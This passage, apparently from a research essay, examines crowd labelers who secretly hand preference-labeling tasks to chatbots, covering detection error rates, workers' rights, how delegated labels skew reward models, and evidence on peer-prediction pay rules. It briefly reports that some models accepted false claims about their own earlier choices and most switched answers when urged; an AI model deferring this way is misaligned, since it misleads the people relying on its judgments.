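| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% |

These are a vendor's results for its own product, and Westwood's objection that outsiders can't test it applies here too. Even with no false alarms among 125 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

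The 98.7% figure also depends on what share of the tested responses came from AI. If both figures for written answers come from the same test, AI responses must have made up at least 31% of the sample. Suppose the check catches 90% of AI responses. If only 8% of responses involved AI, as Xu and Malkin estimated for their basic Prolific survey, 93% of flags would be correct. That would fall to 60% if only 1% of responses involved AI.

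### False accusations

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelers delegate, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test flags 90 people who delegated and 45 who didn't, so one in three of those flagged is innocent. That proportion depends heavily on how common delegation is.

| Delegates among 1,000 labelers | Delegates flagged | Careful people flagged | Share of the flagged who are careful |
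|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 11% |

Many text detectors have far higher false positive rates than this. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested several and found that RoBERTa, an open-source detector, wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of human text, depending on the conditions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* had language models judge survey answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. On average, GPT-3.5 classified 6% of them as AI-generated and GPT-4 classified 42%. At GPT-4's rate, a requester would wrongly accuse about 380 of 900 careful labelers.

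The paper also tests flagging people's survey answers that are nearly identical to chatbot answers generated in advance. The strictest version flagged 0.16% of answers from before ChatGPT's release and only about 2% of those from after it. The method rarely flags an answer wrongly, but it probably misses most AI use.

Small error rates add up for people who do a lot of work. At 0.6% per submission, a labeler who makes 100 honest submissions has a 45% chance of at least one false flag and a 12% chance of two or more, if the errors are independent. They may not be, because someone who always drafts answers in a separate document could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly.

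A flag is therefore better grounds for a further check than for dismissal. The requester could give the 135 flagged labelers in the first example ten golden questions that the chatbot gets wrong. If the 90 who delegate each do so for half their tasks, about 75 of them would fail, along with one or two of the 45 careful labelers. The golden questions help because a labeler's typing habits have little to do with how well they answer them. A second check based on pasting or typing would tend to flag the same innocent people again.

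### Privacy and the right to contest

Golden questions and spot checks use only a labeler's submitted answers, while activity records require the requester to watch how the labeler works. *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*, an article on the German technology site The Decoder, reports that the researchers who ran the 2023 Mechanical Turk study considered unannounced keystroke monitoring ethically questionable. Telling labelers about the monitoring lets them decline the work and may itself deter delegation.

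The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets rules for platforms that use software to manage workers, including those for online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. According to Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*, platforms may not process workers' private conversations or collect personal data while workers are not working or offering to work. Platforms must also tell workers about automated monitoring and explain suspensions. The National Law Review adds that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

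Workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). But these rights depend on national laws, and all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to pass the laws, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Many labelers also live outside the EU.

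Prolific describes its procedure in a help page for participants, also called *What are authenticity checks?*. A flagged participant gets a warning, and the researcher decides whether to reject the submission. The participant can ask the researcher to reconsider and then use a dispute process. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, and support staff can't lift or shorten the ban. Prolific promises that a person will review the case before it puts an account on hold because of these flags.

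Labelers can contest an accusation only if they know what it is based on, and reviewers on OpenAI projects may not tell them. Similarly, a labeler who fails golden questions could reasonably ask to see them, since some of the official answers may be wrong, but a requester who shows them may not be able to use them again. The requester could have a second reviewer, who doesn't know the official answers, redo the disputed questions, or could disclose the questions and budget for replacing them.

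## Whether human labels add anything to a model's

Checking for delegation is worthwhile only if delegated labels are worse than human ones. If a chatbot's labels are as good as those of hired people, a requester who unknowingly buys them has good data and has merely overpaid. The problem would then be the secrecy, and the sensible response would be to let labelers use models openly or to run the model without them.

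### How close models come to people

This argument dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT classify tweets and news articles, for example by topic or stance. Across four datasets, it was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. At those prices, a requester whose labelers all delegated to ChatGPT would pay about thirty times what it would cost to get the same answers from ChatGPT directly.

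More recent models also compare well with careful people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students, 165 online workers and 13 models applied the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies, for example to decide whether a text was about taxes. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The online workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

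The students, who also wrote the paper, conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coding. Unclear rules caused much of the disagreement. When the students rewrote the rules for one study, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the rules for the main comparison, which may have favored the models. But the main findings held for three studies that came with their own detailed rules.

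*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace labelers. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The requester leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, counting a tie as a win for both. The model gets an allowance of 10 to 20 percentage points for being cheaper, and the allowance is largest when the people are experts. If a statistical test then shows that the model beats at least half of the people, the requester can justify using it.

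Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labeling, in which three experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. But MT-Bench was also hard to pass because it had only 120 comparisons, each judged by about two experts. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of comparisons, so a current model might pass with more data.

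*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could take one person's place in a group without changing how well the group agreed. The study replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini. The model passed a statistical test of equivalence among 19 people rating films, where alpha, the measure of agreement, stayed at 0.199. It failed the test among 43 people judging the truth of political statements about COVID-19.

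The failure is weak evidence that the model judged facts differently. Alpha barely changed there either, from 0.098 to 0.100, and replacing a person with random answers lowered it only to 0.090. People agreed so little about the statements that replacing one person hardly affected alpha. For the films, the model received only a list of titles and an instruction to answer like an average viewer. He and colleagues think it could do this because its training text contained many opinions about films. If so, its answers summarize what people had already written, which is less useful to a requester who wants opinions on something new.

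Several labelers' combined judgment may be more accurate than a model's, even when the model is more accurate than each labeler alone. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and each labeler only 65%. If the labelers err independently, a majority vote among five of them is right 76% of the time, while a vote among five labelers who delegate to the chatbot is no more accurate than the chatbot alone. The gain would be smaller in practice, because people often mislabel the same difficult texts.

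### A label as evidence about people

These comparisons all measure label quality by agreement. That suits tasks with a rulebook, where everyone should give the same answer. But requesters collect preference labels to learn what people like and how much their tastes differ.

A labeler can score well on agreement while hiding those differences. Suppose 60% of people prefer the rhyming goldfish poem and 40% prefer the looser one. Two randomly chosen people who answer honestly agree $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. A chatbot that always chooses the rhyming poem agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so it scores higher than the average honest person even though its answers never reflect the preference of the 40%.

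Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with a fixed set of answers. The ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer. They suggest a modified test for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

Losing the minority's labels also distorts training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two poems' scores. If every label favored the rhyming poem, each round of training would widen the gap, and the reward model would come to predict a mild majority preference with near certainty.

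A requester could ask a model to estimate the split rather than choose a poem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found such estimates fairly good for whole populations. But the requester would still need some real opinions to check them, and a delegate supplies only a single choice.

Models' answers can lack variety on questions of fact too. In the fact-checking data used by He and colleagues, GPT-4o mini stayed near the middle of the scale and avoided firm verdicts of true or false. Models also do worse on some kinds of judgment than on others. In one dataset used by Calderon and colleagues, experts rated ten qualities of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. All six models could replace the experts in rating sensitivity, but none could for four of the other qualities. The qualities that models struggled to rate often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

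The gap is smaller with newer models. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) paid 599 people on Prolific to compare messages that an AI assistant might send for a user. Labelers marked whether each message leaked private information and whether it left out something relevant. What counts as a leak depends on what people expect in the situation, so human judgment is part of the definition. The researchers carefully labeled 60 messages themselves and used these labels as the standard.

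They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which also allows for chance. On leaks, the paid labelers' majority vote scored 0.62 against the researchers' labels, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 without seeing any human labels. When GPT-5.5 also read the labelers' comments on the other message in the pair, it scored 0.67. With these comments, the average for four models rose from 0.45 to 0.54 on leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 on omissions. Sixty messages are too few to conclude much from one model's result, but the averages suggest that human comments contain useful information that the models don't supply alone. Conditioned CA is meant to detect the same kind of added information in labelers' choices.

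### Whether careful labels record real preferences

Human labels are useful evidence about people only if they record something reasonably stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many don't. They draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed a preference on the spot based on how the question was worded.

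Two public datasets include pairs of similar items that the same person rated on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

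In the dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. It also varied with the wording and subject of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so a requester couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

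The 18.6% shows that the verdict depends on which raters a requester keeps, but not which verdict is right. A person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Delegates can also look consistent, so a requester who filters for consistency may keep them and remove some of the people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

Ratings on a 100-point scale are also likely to be less stable than choices between two responses. Someone who rates a greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply on both days. The paper accepts that choices between a clearly better response and a clearly worse one probably reflect real preferences. Its argument applies most strongly to values and close calls, where a requester has the most to learn from people.

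In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant's written reason didn't mention the switch. Some people defended the answer they had rejected. One praised an answer about the "morning star" as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

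This result is weaker evidence against preference labels than it first appears, because participants made their original choices themselves, before the swap. Some people also noticed the swap without objecting, since nine participants who never mentioned it in their reasons described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. A more direct concern is that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin flips would match 50%. The experiment also shows that a sensible written reason is poor evidence of a considered choice, even when a person wrote it.

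Models have related weaknesses. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead named the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of cases. A requester who replaces people with models to get more stable labels would therefore still have to word prompts carefully.

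When human labels are unstable, it is better to word questions more clearly, repeat some of them and ask more people than to accept delegated labels. Quirks that differ from person to person partly cancel out, while labels delegated to one chatbot share the same quirks. However, less consistent raters leaned towards lower harm scores, and adding more such raters would not remove that lean.

### What delegation does to a reward model

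Suppose labelers compare short poems with long ones. People prefer the short poem 60% of the time, but a popular chatbot chooses it only 10% of the time. If 30% of labelers delegate, the short poem's share of the labels is

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.1=0.45$$

The reward model then learns that people prefer long poems. If the same 30% clicked at random, the share would be

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.5=0.57$$

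and the reward model would still learn the right preference, only more weakly. The last column of the table gives the score gap in favor of the short poem under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Labelers | Labels for the short poem | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | +0.41 |
| 30% click at random | 57% | +0.28 |
| 20% delegate | 50% | 0 |
| 30% delegate | 45% | −0.20 |

Buying more labels helps when labelers sometimes click at random, since a requester with 1,000 labels is almost certain to find the right preference. But it hurts when 30% of labelers delegate to a language model, since the same number of labels makes the requester almost certain to find the wrong one.

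The reversal may not show up in average label quality. Suppose these poem comparisons make up a tenth of the dataset. On the rest, 80% of people prefer the better response, and the chatbot chooses it 85% of the time. If 30% of labelers delegate, the share of labels that match the majority's real preference falls only from 78.0% to 77.9%, because slightly better labels on the rest nearly offset the reversal. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same labelers wouldn't reveal the reversal either, since those labels have the same bias.

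Reward models can also lose much of what they learn from people and still pass a standard accuracy test. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on 160,800 human comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on the unaltered test comparisons by 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved once about 16% of the comparisons were swapped for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one.

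The formula shows how this can happen. If 60% of people prefer a response, swapping 30% of the labels reduces that share to 54% and cuts the score gap from 0.41 to 0.16. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which response scores higher, and that is still the same one. Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. A model trained with half the labels swapped chose no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of responses grew.

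The effect of bad labels depended heavily on which comparisons had them. Swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps almost eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This matters for delegation because people tend to use chatbots for difficult items.

But a chatbot's answer usually does less damage than a swapped label. In the constructed example, a careful labeler and the chatbot disagree on 38% of tasks, so if 30% of labelers delegate, only about 11% of labels change. If the chatbot's mistakes are scattered, they will barely harm the reward model. The damage is greatest on the kinds of comparison where the chatbot's choices differ systematically from people's preferences.

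### Training on human and model judgments

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested what people and models each contribute to the training data. They began with a reward model trained on a small set of checked comparisons, then added public comparisons of uneven quality. When language models alone decided which of these to keep, the average score on reward-model benchmarks rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people did the checking, it rose by 2.3 points. When language models saw similar human-labeled comparisons before deciding, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they did not.

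In another test, the same people worked with different amounts of help.

| What the people could use | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what makes a good answer | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment is too small to mean much, because the three sets of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them. Most of the improvement came when people had tools, including chatbots, which they could consult but not leave the whole decision to. These results support paying for people with tools more than paying for unaided opinions. However, several of the benchmarks reward correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where looking things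 up helps more than it would with poems. The model-only result may also be out of date, since the researchers suggest that their 2025 models may have been too weak as judges.

The human contribution is easier to isolate in the training experiments by Tamber and colleagues. They trained three small models to write better messages, using a fixed copy of each original model as the judge. Training made the models worse when the judge had no human comments, but when it could read labelers' comments on two example messages for the same task, the share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission rose from 13–19% to 27–33%. The small judges may have needed more human help than a leading model would. The two models that graded the results also saw human comments, so the grading favored messages that fitted those comments.

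Neither experiment varied the share of labelers who secretly delegate, so the reversed preference for short poems is calculated rather than observed, though it follows directly from how requesters combine labels.

### Help in the open

*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that platforms should accept labelers' use of models. It calls bans probably futile because detection is an arms race. It recommends that platforms build models into suitable tasks, teach labelers about the risks, and give a qualification to those who use models well. Labelers would gradually spend less time making labels and more time auditing a model's, though the piece warns that auditing can be slow. It also predicts that labels will become less varied, and it recommends keeping people involved, partly to avoid a loop in which AI trains AI.

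In the 2023 study of Prolific workers, a direct request and a barrier to copying together cut estimated model use by almost half, so "futile" is too strong. But much of the use remained, so there is still a case for openness even if bans partly work. If labelers disclose a model's help, the requester can compare assisted labels with unassisted ones and stop paying for answers it could generate itself.

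But disclosure doesn't make an assisted label independent of the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 Prolific workers to measure how a model's suggestions influence labelers, an effect known as *anchoring*. The workers read quotes from community discussions, such as New Yorkers talking about vaccines, and chose which themes applied. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either in a list or already highlighted among the possible answers.

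Workers followed the suggestions often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions saved no time. On the New York quotes, workers without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per quote and workers with them averaged 66 to 91, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. Assisted workers were more confident in their answers. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the others, so the suggestions probably influenced people who were paying attention. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

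Anchoring also makes a model look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the models against labels from assisted workers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. In the constructed example, a careful labeler and the chatbot agree on 62% of tasks. If the labeler saw the chatbot's answers and switched to them on half of the remaining tasks, agreement would rise to 81%, although the chatbot would be no more accurate. A requester might then conclude that it no longer needed labelers.

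The privacy study by Tamber and colleagues used a different order of work to limit anchoring. Labelers first marked leaks and omissions, chose the message they preferred and explained why. The page showed an AI-generated comparison of the two messages only after labelers had submitted these answers. The comparison listed the information in each message and the items that appeared in only one, without judging whether anything was private or relevant. Labelers could then revise their answers, for instance if they had overlooked a phone number.

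A requester could do the same with preference labels and store both versions. The requester would use the first as evidence of what people like, and might prefer the second where a factual detail matters. Comparing them would show how often the analysis changes people's minds and whether it pushes them in one direction. The requester would need to check this even if the model never recommended a response, because a neutral summary can still influence people through what it includes.

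This procedure protects the first answer only from the requester's own model. A labeler can still paste both messages into a private chatbot before answering. Promising help later may remove one reason to do that, but it offers little to someone who wants to avoid reading the messages.

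## Whether labelers respond to scoring rules

A scoring rule can deter delegation only if labelers change how they work in response. The earlier calculations assumed that they do, and that they choose whatever earns the highest average score. A real labeler has to understand the rule, or believe the requester's description of it, and find the money worth the extra effort.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 rules for paying people whose answers nobody can check. Lehmann found few trials with real people and mostly weak evidence, and concluded that using the rules in science, policy or business "cannot be recommended yet." In some trials, researchers showed people how their answers would determine their pay, while in others they said only that honest answers would earn the most.

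### Workers who can see the payoffs

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, turned peer prediction into a game on Mechanical Turk. Groups of three or four players imagined they were children collecting Halloween candy. Each player secretly received M&M's or gummy bears from the same house. M&M's made up 20% of the candies at one kind of house and 70% at the other, and players didn't know which kind they were visiting. A clown then asked the players what they had received and paid each one based on their own claim and the others' claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy. The candy stands for a labeler's private opinion, and the clown stands for the requester.

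Nearly 2,000 people played 20 or 30 rounds each. They earned $1 plus their average reward, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. The researchers tried four payment tables, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

| Version | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all always claim the same candy | Games that ended in blind agreement | Games that ended with everyone honest |
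|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | 46% on M&M's | 5% or less |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, with one player dissenting | 0% |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | 0% |

In the first two versions of the game, players earned more by agreeing blindly than by reporting honestly, and many groups found this strategy in a game that typically lasted five minutes. Some players wrote afterwards that they had deliberately chosen gummy bears because they had worked out that the others were more likely to have received them.

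Correlated agreement would have paid nothing for such claims. Versions 3 and 4 are a closer guide to correlated agreement, because they also made it unprofitable for everyone to claim the same candy. Blind agreement nearly disappeared, but no group ended up honest. More than half of the players in version 3 made nearly random claims, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

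411 of the participants played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. If players in groups of three had been equally honest, all three would have told the truth in every round in about 30% of games. Paying by peer prediction therefore seems to have made people less honest than paying a flat rate did.

The game is an easy test for flat pay, however, because naming the candy in one's hand takes no effort. Comparing two long responses can take minutes, and flat pay gives a labeler no reason to spend them. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit work in which honest reporting takes much more effort than gaming the rule. Their players also needed several rounds of watching one another to coordinate, whereas labelers who use the same chatbot coordinate without trying.

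In one experiment, honesty did require extra work. As Lehmann describes it, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) asked people which of two boxes of colored marbles was the "true" one. Participants could draw a marble from the true box before choosing if they first did an extra unpaid task. One group earned money for picking the right box, another received a flat fee, and a third was paid according to other participants' choices, under a rule related to BTS. The researchers explained the payoffs in full and didn't hint that honesty was the best strategy. The group paid for correct answers did the most extra work, the flat-fee group did the least, and the group paid according to others' choices fell significantly between the two.

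This is the clearest evidence that people will work harder for a score based on their peers' answers. But drawing a marble was the only way to learn anything about the boxes, so participants couldn't avoid the work the way a labeler can by using a chatbot.

Karger and colleagues (2021) also found that scoring rules affected effort, according to Lehmann. They gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people from Prolific and told one group that they would earn the most by predicting an expert panel's forecasts. This group was significantly more accurate than people with no such incentive. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as a group whose pay depended on what happened. However, the panel was separate from the participants, and its members had their own reasons to be accurate. The result is therefore better evidence about comparing labelers with trusted reviewers than about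 comparing them with one another.

### Classrooms and platforms

In a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, an early labeling platform, two players saw the same image and earned points, not money, when their descriptions matched. The game paired strangers at random and banned some words to make collusion harder. It produced image labels cheaply, but the labels were less detailed. Lehmann points out that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type "lynx," because the partner probably won't know the species.

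Two later studies used the *peer truth serum*, which rewards agreement on a rare answer more than agreement on a common one. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used it for students grading one another's work in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) for online workers answering questions about themselves. Both teams explained only the basic features of the rule to participants. Lehmann reports small but significant improvements in data quality, though it is unclear whether the participants understood how the rule rewarded them.

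### Workers who hear only that honesty pays

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) is hard to explain, and Prelec suggested that requesters could instead assure people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that most tests of BTS actually test the assurance, which a requester could give without scoring anyone.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers to analyze content. Workers were more accurate under treatments that offered money and also asked them to think about how their peers would respond, such as Bayesian truth serum. Most other treatments had weak effects. The design doesn't show whether Bayesian truth serum helped because of the promised reward or because thinking about other people's answers makes workers read more carefully.

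Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, got a less favorable result from the same platform. Workers rated how credible tweets were, after passing a reading test and a short training exercise. The researchers offered 40 workers a BTS bonus and told them that "surprisingly common" answers would improve their chances of getting it. Another 40 could earn a bonus for matching the majority, and 40 more could earn one for giving the answer that other workers judged most plausible. A fourth group chose the best of the earlier answers and had no bonus. Agreement with the most common answer was lowest under BTS.

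That comparison favors the majority bonus, which paid workers for exactly what the researchers measured. When the researchers compared the ratings with those of three librarians, they found no significant difference between the groups. No group rated the same tweets for ordinary pay, so the trial can't show whether BTS was better than no bonus. Their other experiment, on easier tasks, is more informative about the effect of money in general. Screening and training improved accuracy, but a bonus that could double a worker's pay barely improved it further among workers who had been screened and trained.

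Most of the remaining trials concern admissions and good intentions, which people are tempted to misreport. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously. They told some of the psychologists that BTS rewards truthful answers, linked to Prelec's paper, and paid the rewards to charity. This group admitted to more questionable practices, and the increase was larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend. Lehmann describes the overall effect as slight. The survey also asked what share of offenders would admit to the practice, which allowed for widespread lying. BTS guarantees a reward for honesty only when everyone else is honest.

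Two experiments on donations measured how much the assurance narrows the gap between what people say and what they do. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people what share of their earnings they would donate. Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether their group should donate. The figures are from Lehmann.

| | Real decision | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical question with the assurance |
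|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee: votes in favor of donating | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The assurance removed about nine-tenths of the exaggeration in the first experiment and a little over a third in the second. In Barrage and Lee's study, warning students that people tend to exaggerate worked as well, and the assurance affected only women and inexperienced participants.

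Delegating saves effort, so a trial of careless answering is more relevant. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the assurance, backed by Bayesian truth serum (BTS) payments, made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language knowledge. When the researchers preselected an answer, people who had received the assurance were slightly less likely to keep it, which is a small sign of extra attention.

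The effect also failed to reappear in a later study. Schoenegger had first found, with Prolific users, that the assurance changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, then ran a *registered report*, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the results are known. Using different questions, they found no significant difference between people who heard about BTS and people who didn't. They had agreed in advance to treat such a result as evidence against any effect above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller effect remains possible. The earlier study showed that answers changed, but it couldn't show that they became more honest, because nobody can check whether a stated opinion about philosophy is honest.

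### The score without the assurance

To measure the effect of the scoring itself, researchers have to score people without telling them that honest answers score higher. In one of their five experiments, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones, and showed them a running BTS score with no explanation. As the survey went on, people claimed to recognize fewer of the invented names. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence that the scores taught people to be more accurate.

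Frank and colleagues (2017) found little sign that people learn to report honestly from seeing their scores. In large online experiments, they asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid more for reports of heads and high numbers. Telling people that honesty would pay reduced the exaggeration. Showing them their scores after each report as well made little further difference.

Coin flips are a poor test of BTS, however, because a person's own flip gives no information about anyone else's. Suppose everyone forecasts 50% heads and lying raises the reported share to 60%. Reporting heads then earns an information score of +0.18 and reporting tails earns −0.22, so someone who flipped tails scores higher by lying. If the reports followed that pattern, the assurance made people more honest even though it was false.

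Relying only on the assurance that honesty pays best is risky because, as Lehmann warns, people may stop believing it if researchers use it too often. The risk is greater with labelers, who do similar tasks for weeks and can compare their pay. In the constructed example, BTS pays delegates more than careful labelers once about 11% of labelers delegate, so the assurance would be false in many crowds. Requesters can avoid making this promise by plainly asking labelers not to use AI and warning them about monitoring. In the 2023 trial on Prolific, this combination lowered estimated model use by about six percentage points.

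### Neighbors in Amravati

The largest field test of these ideas took place outside online work. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked 1,345 owners of tiny businesses in the Indian city of Amravati, in groups of about five, to rank themselves and their neighbors on profits, income, assets and how much each business would gain from a $100 grant. The researchers told half of the owners that their answers would help decide who received a grant. The correlation between those owners' rankings and the true figures was about a third lower, because they favored themselves, their relatives and their friends.

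The researchers also randomly selected some groups to receive payments calculated with robust BTS, the version for small groups. The payments made people's reports about others substantially more accurate and reduced favoritism towards family and close friends. They had little effect on people's reports about themselves, perhaps because the chance of a grant outweighed the payment. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalyzed the data, reproduced the main findings, and found a minor coding error that didn't change the conclusions.

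This is stronger evidence than the online experiments, because the researchers could compare the answers with real outcomes and the temptation to lie was substantial. But they compared payment with no payment, so the result could be due to the scoring or simply to the offer of money for truthful answers. Conditions were also unusually good for honesty. The owners already knew their neighbors well, so ranking them accurately took little effort, and they answered behind privacy screens with a surveyor beside them. Labelers, by contrast, work alone and have to read both responses before they can answer honestly.

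### Scores that rank people fairly

A scoring rule that rewards honesty on average can still pay some people unfairly. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) proposes also judging rules by their *measurement integrity*, which concerns whether the rewards people actually receive are fair. This matters for labeling because a labeler receives one payment for a batch of work, not the average of many possible payments.

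The constructed example shows how much scores depend on luck. Suppose a careful labeler and a less diligent one work among careful peers, and the requester scores each task under CA against one randomly chosen peer. The careful labeler averages 0.18. A labeler who reads half the tasks and clicks at random on the rest averages 0.09, and one who delegates averages 0.12. The table gives the approximate chance that the careful labeler scores higher than the less diligent one, counting a tie as half.

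| Tasks per labeler | Careful labeler beats one who reads half the tasks | Careful labeler beats a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68% | 62% |
| 180 | 89% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 25 tasks, about the average for NVIDIA's labelers, the delegate would earn more nearly 40% of the time. Scoring each answer against several peers would reduce the noise, but the requester would have to buy a label from each peer for every task.

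Noisy scores also make a rule harder to learn from. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes connect variable scores with unfairness, many people's aversion to risk, and how well participants learn. A labeler who used a chatbot for one batch of 25 and did another carefully would see the chatbot batch score higher 38% of the time, and might conclude that delegating raises scores.

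Shnayder and Parkes calculated what various scoring rules would have paid for three million peer grades by students on the online course platform edX. Such simulations can show whether a rule would pay honest people fairly, but as Lehmann argues, they can't show whether it would make anyone honest, because the people in the data were not responding to it. Zhang and colleagues' tests of conditioned CA have the same limit because they reused existing labels.

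### Trials from before chatbots

Nearly all of these trials appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The experiments on Mechanical Turk date from 2015 or earlier, and the work in Amravati began in 2015. Timko and colleagues' study of online workers appeared in 2023, but it concerned what people reported about themselves, which is information a chatbot doesn't have.

In those trials, a dishonest participant had to invent an answer or guess what others would say. Delegating differs from both because it gives a labeler, with little effort, an informed answer that matches those of other labelers who delegate. The trials also measured honesty or accuracy, and delegation can leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. A rule that discouraged people from inventing answers might therefore not discourage them from copying a chatbot's.

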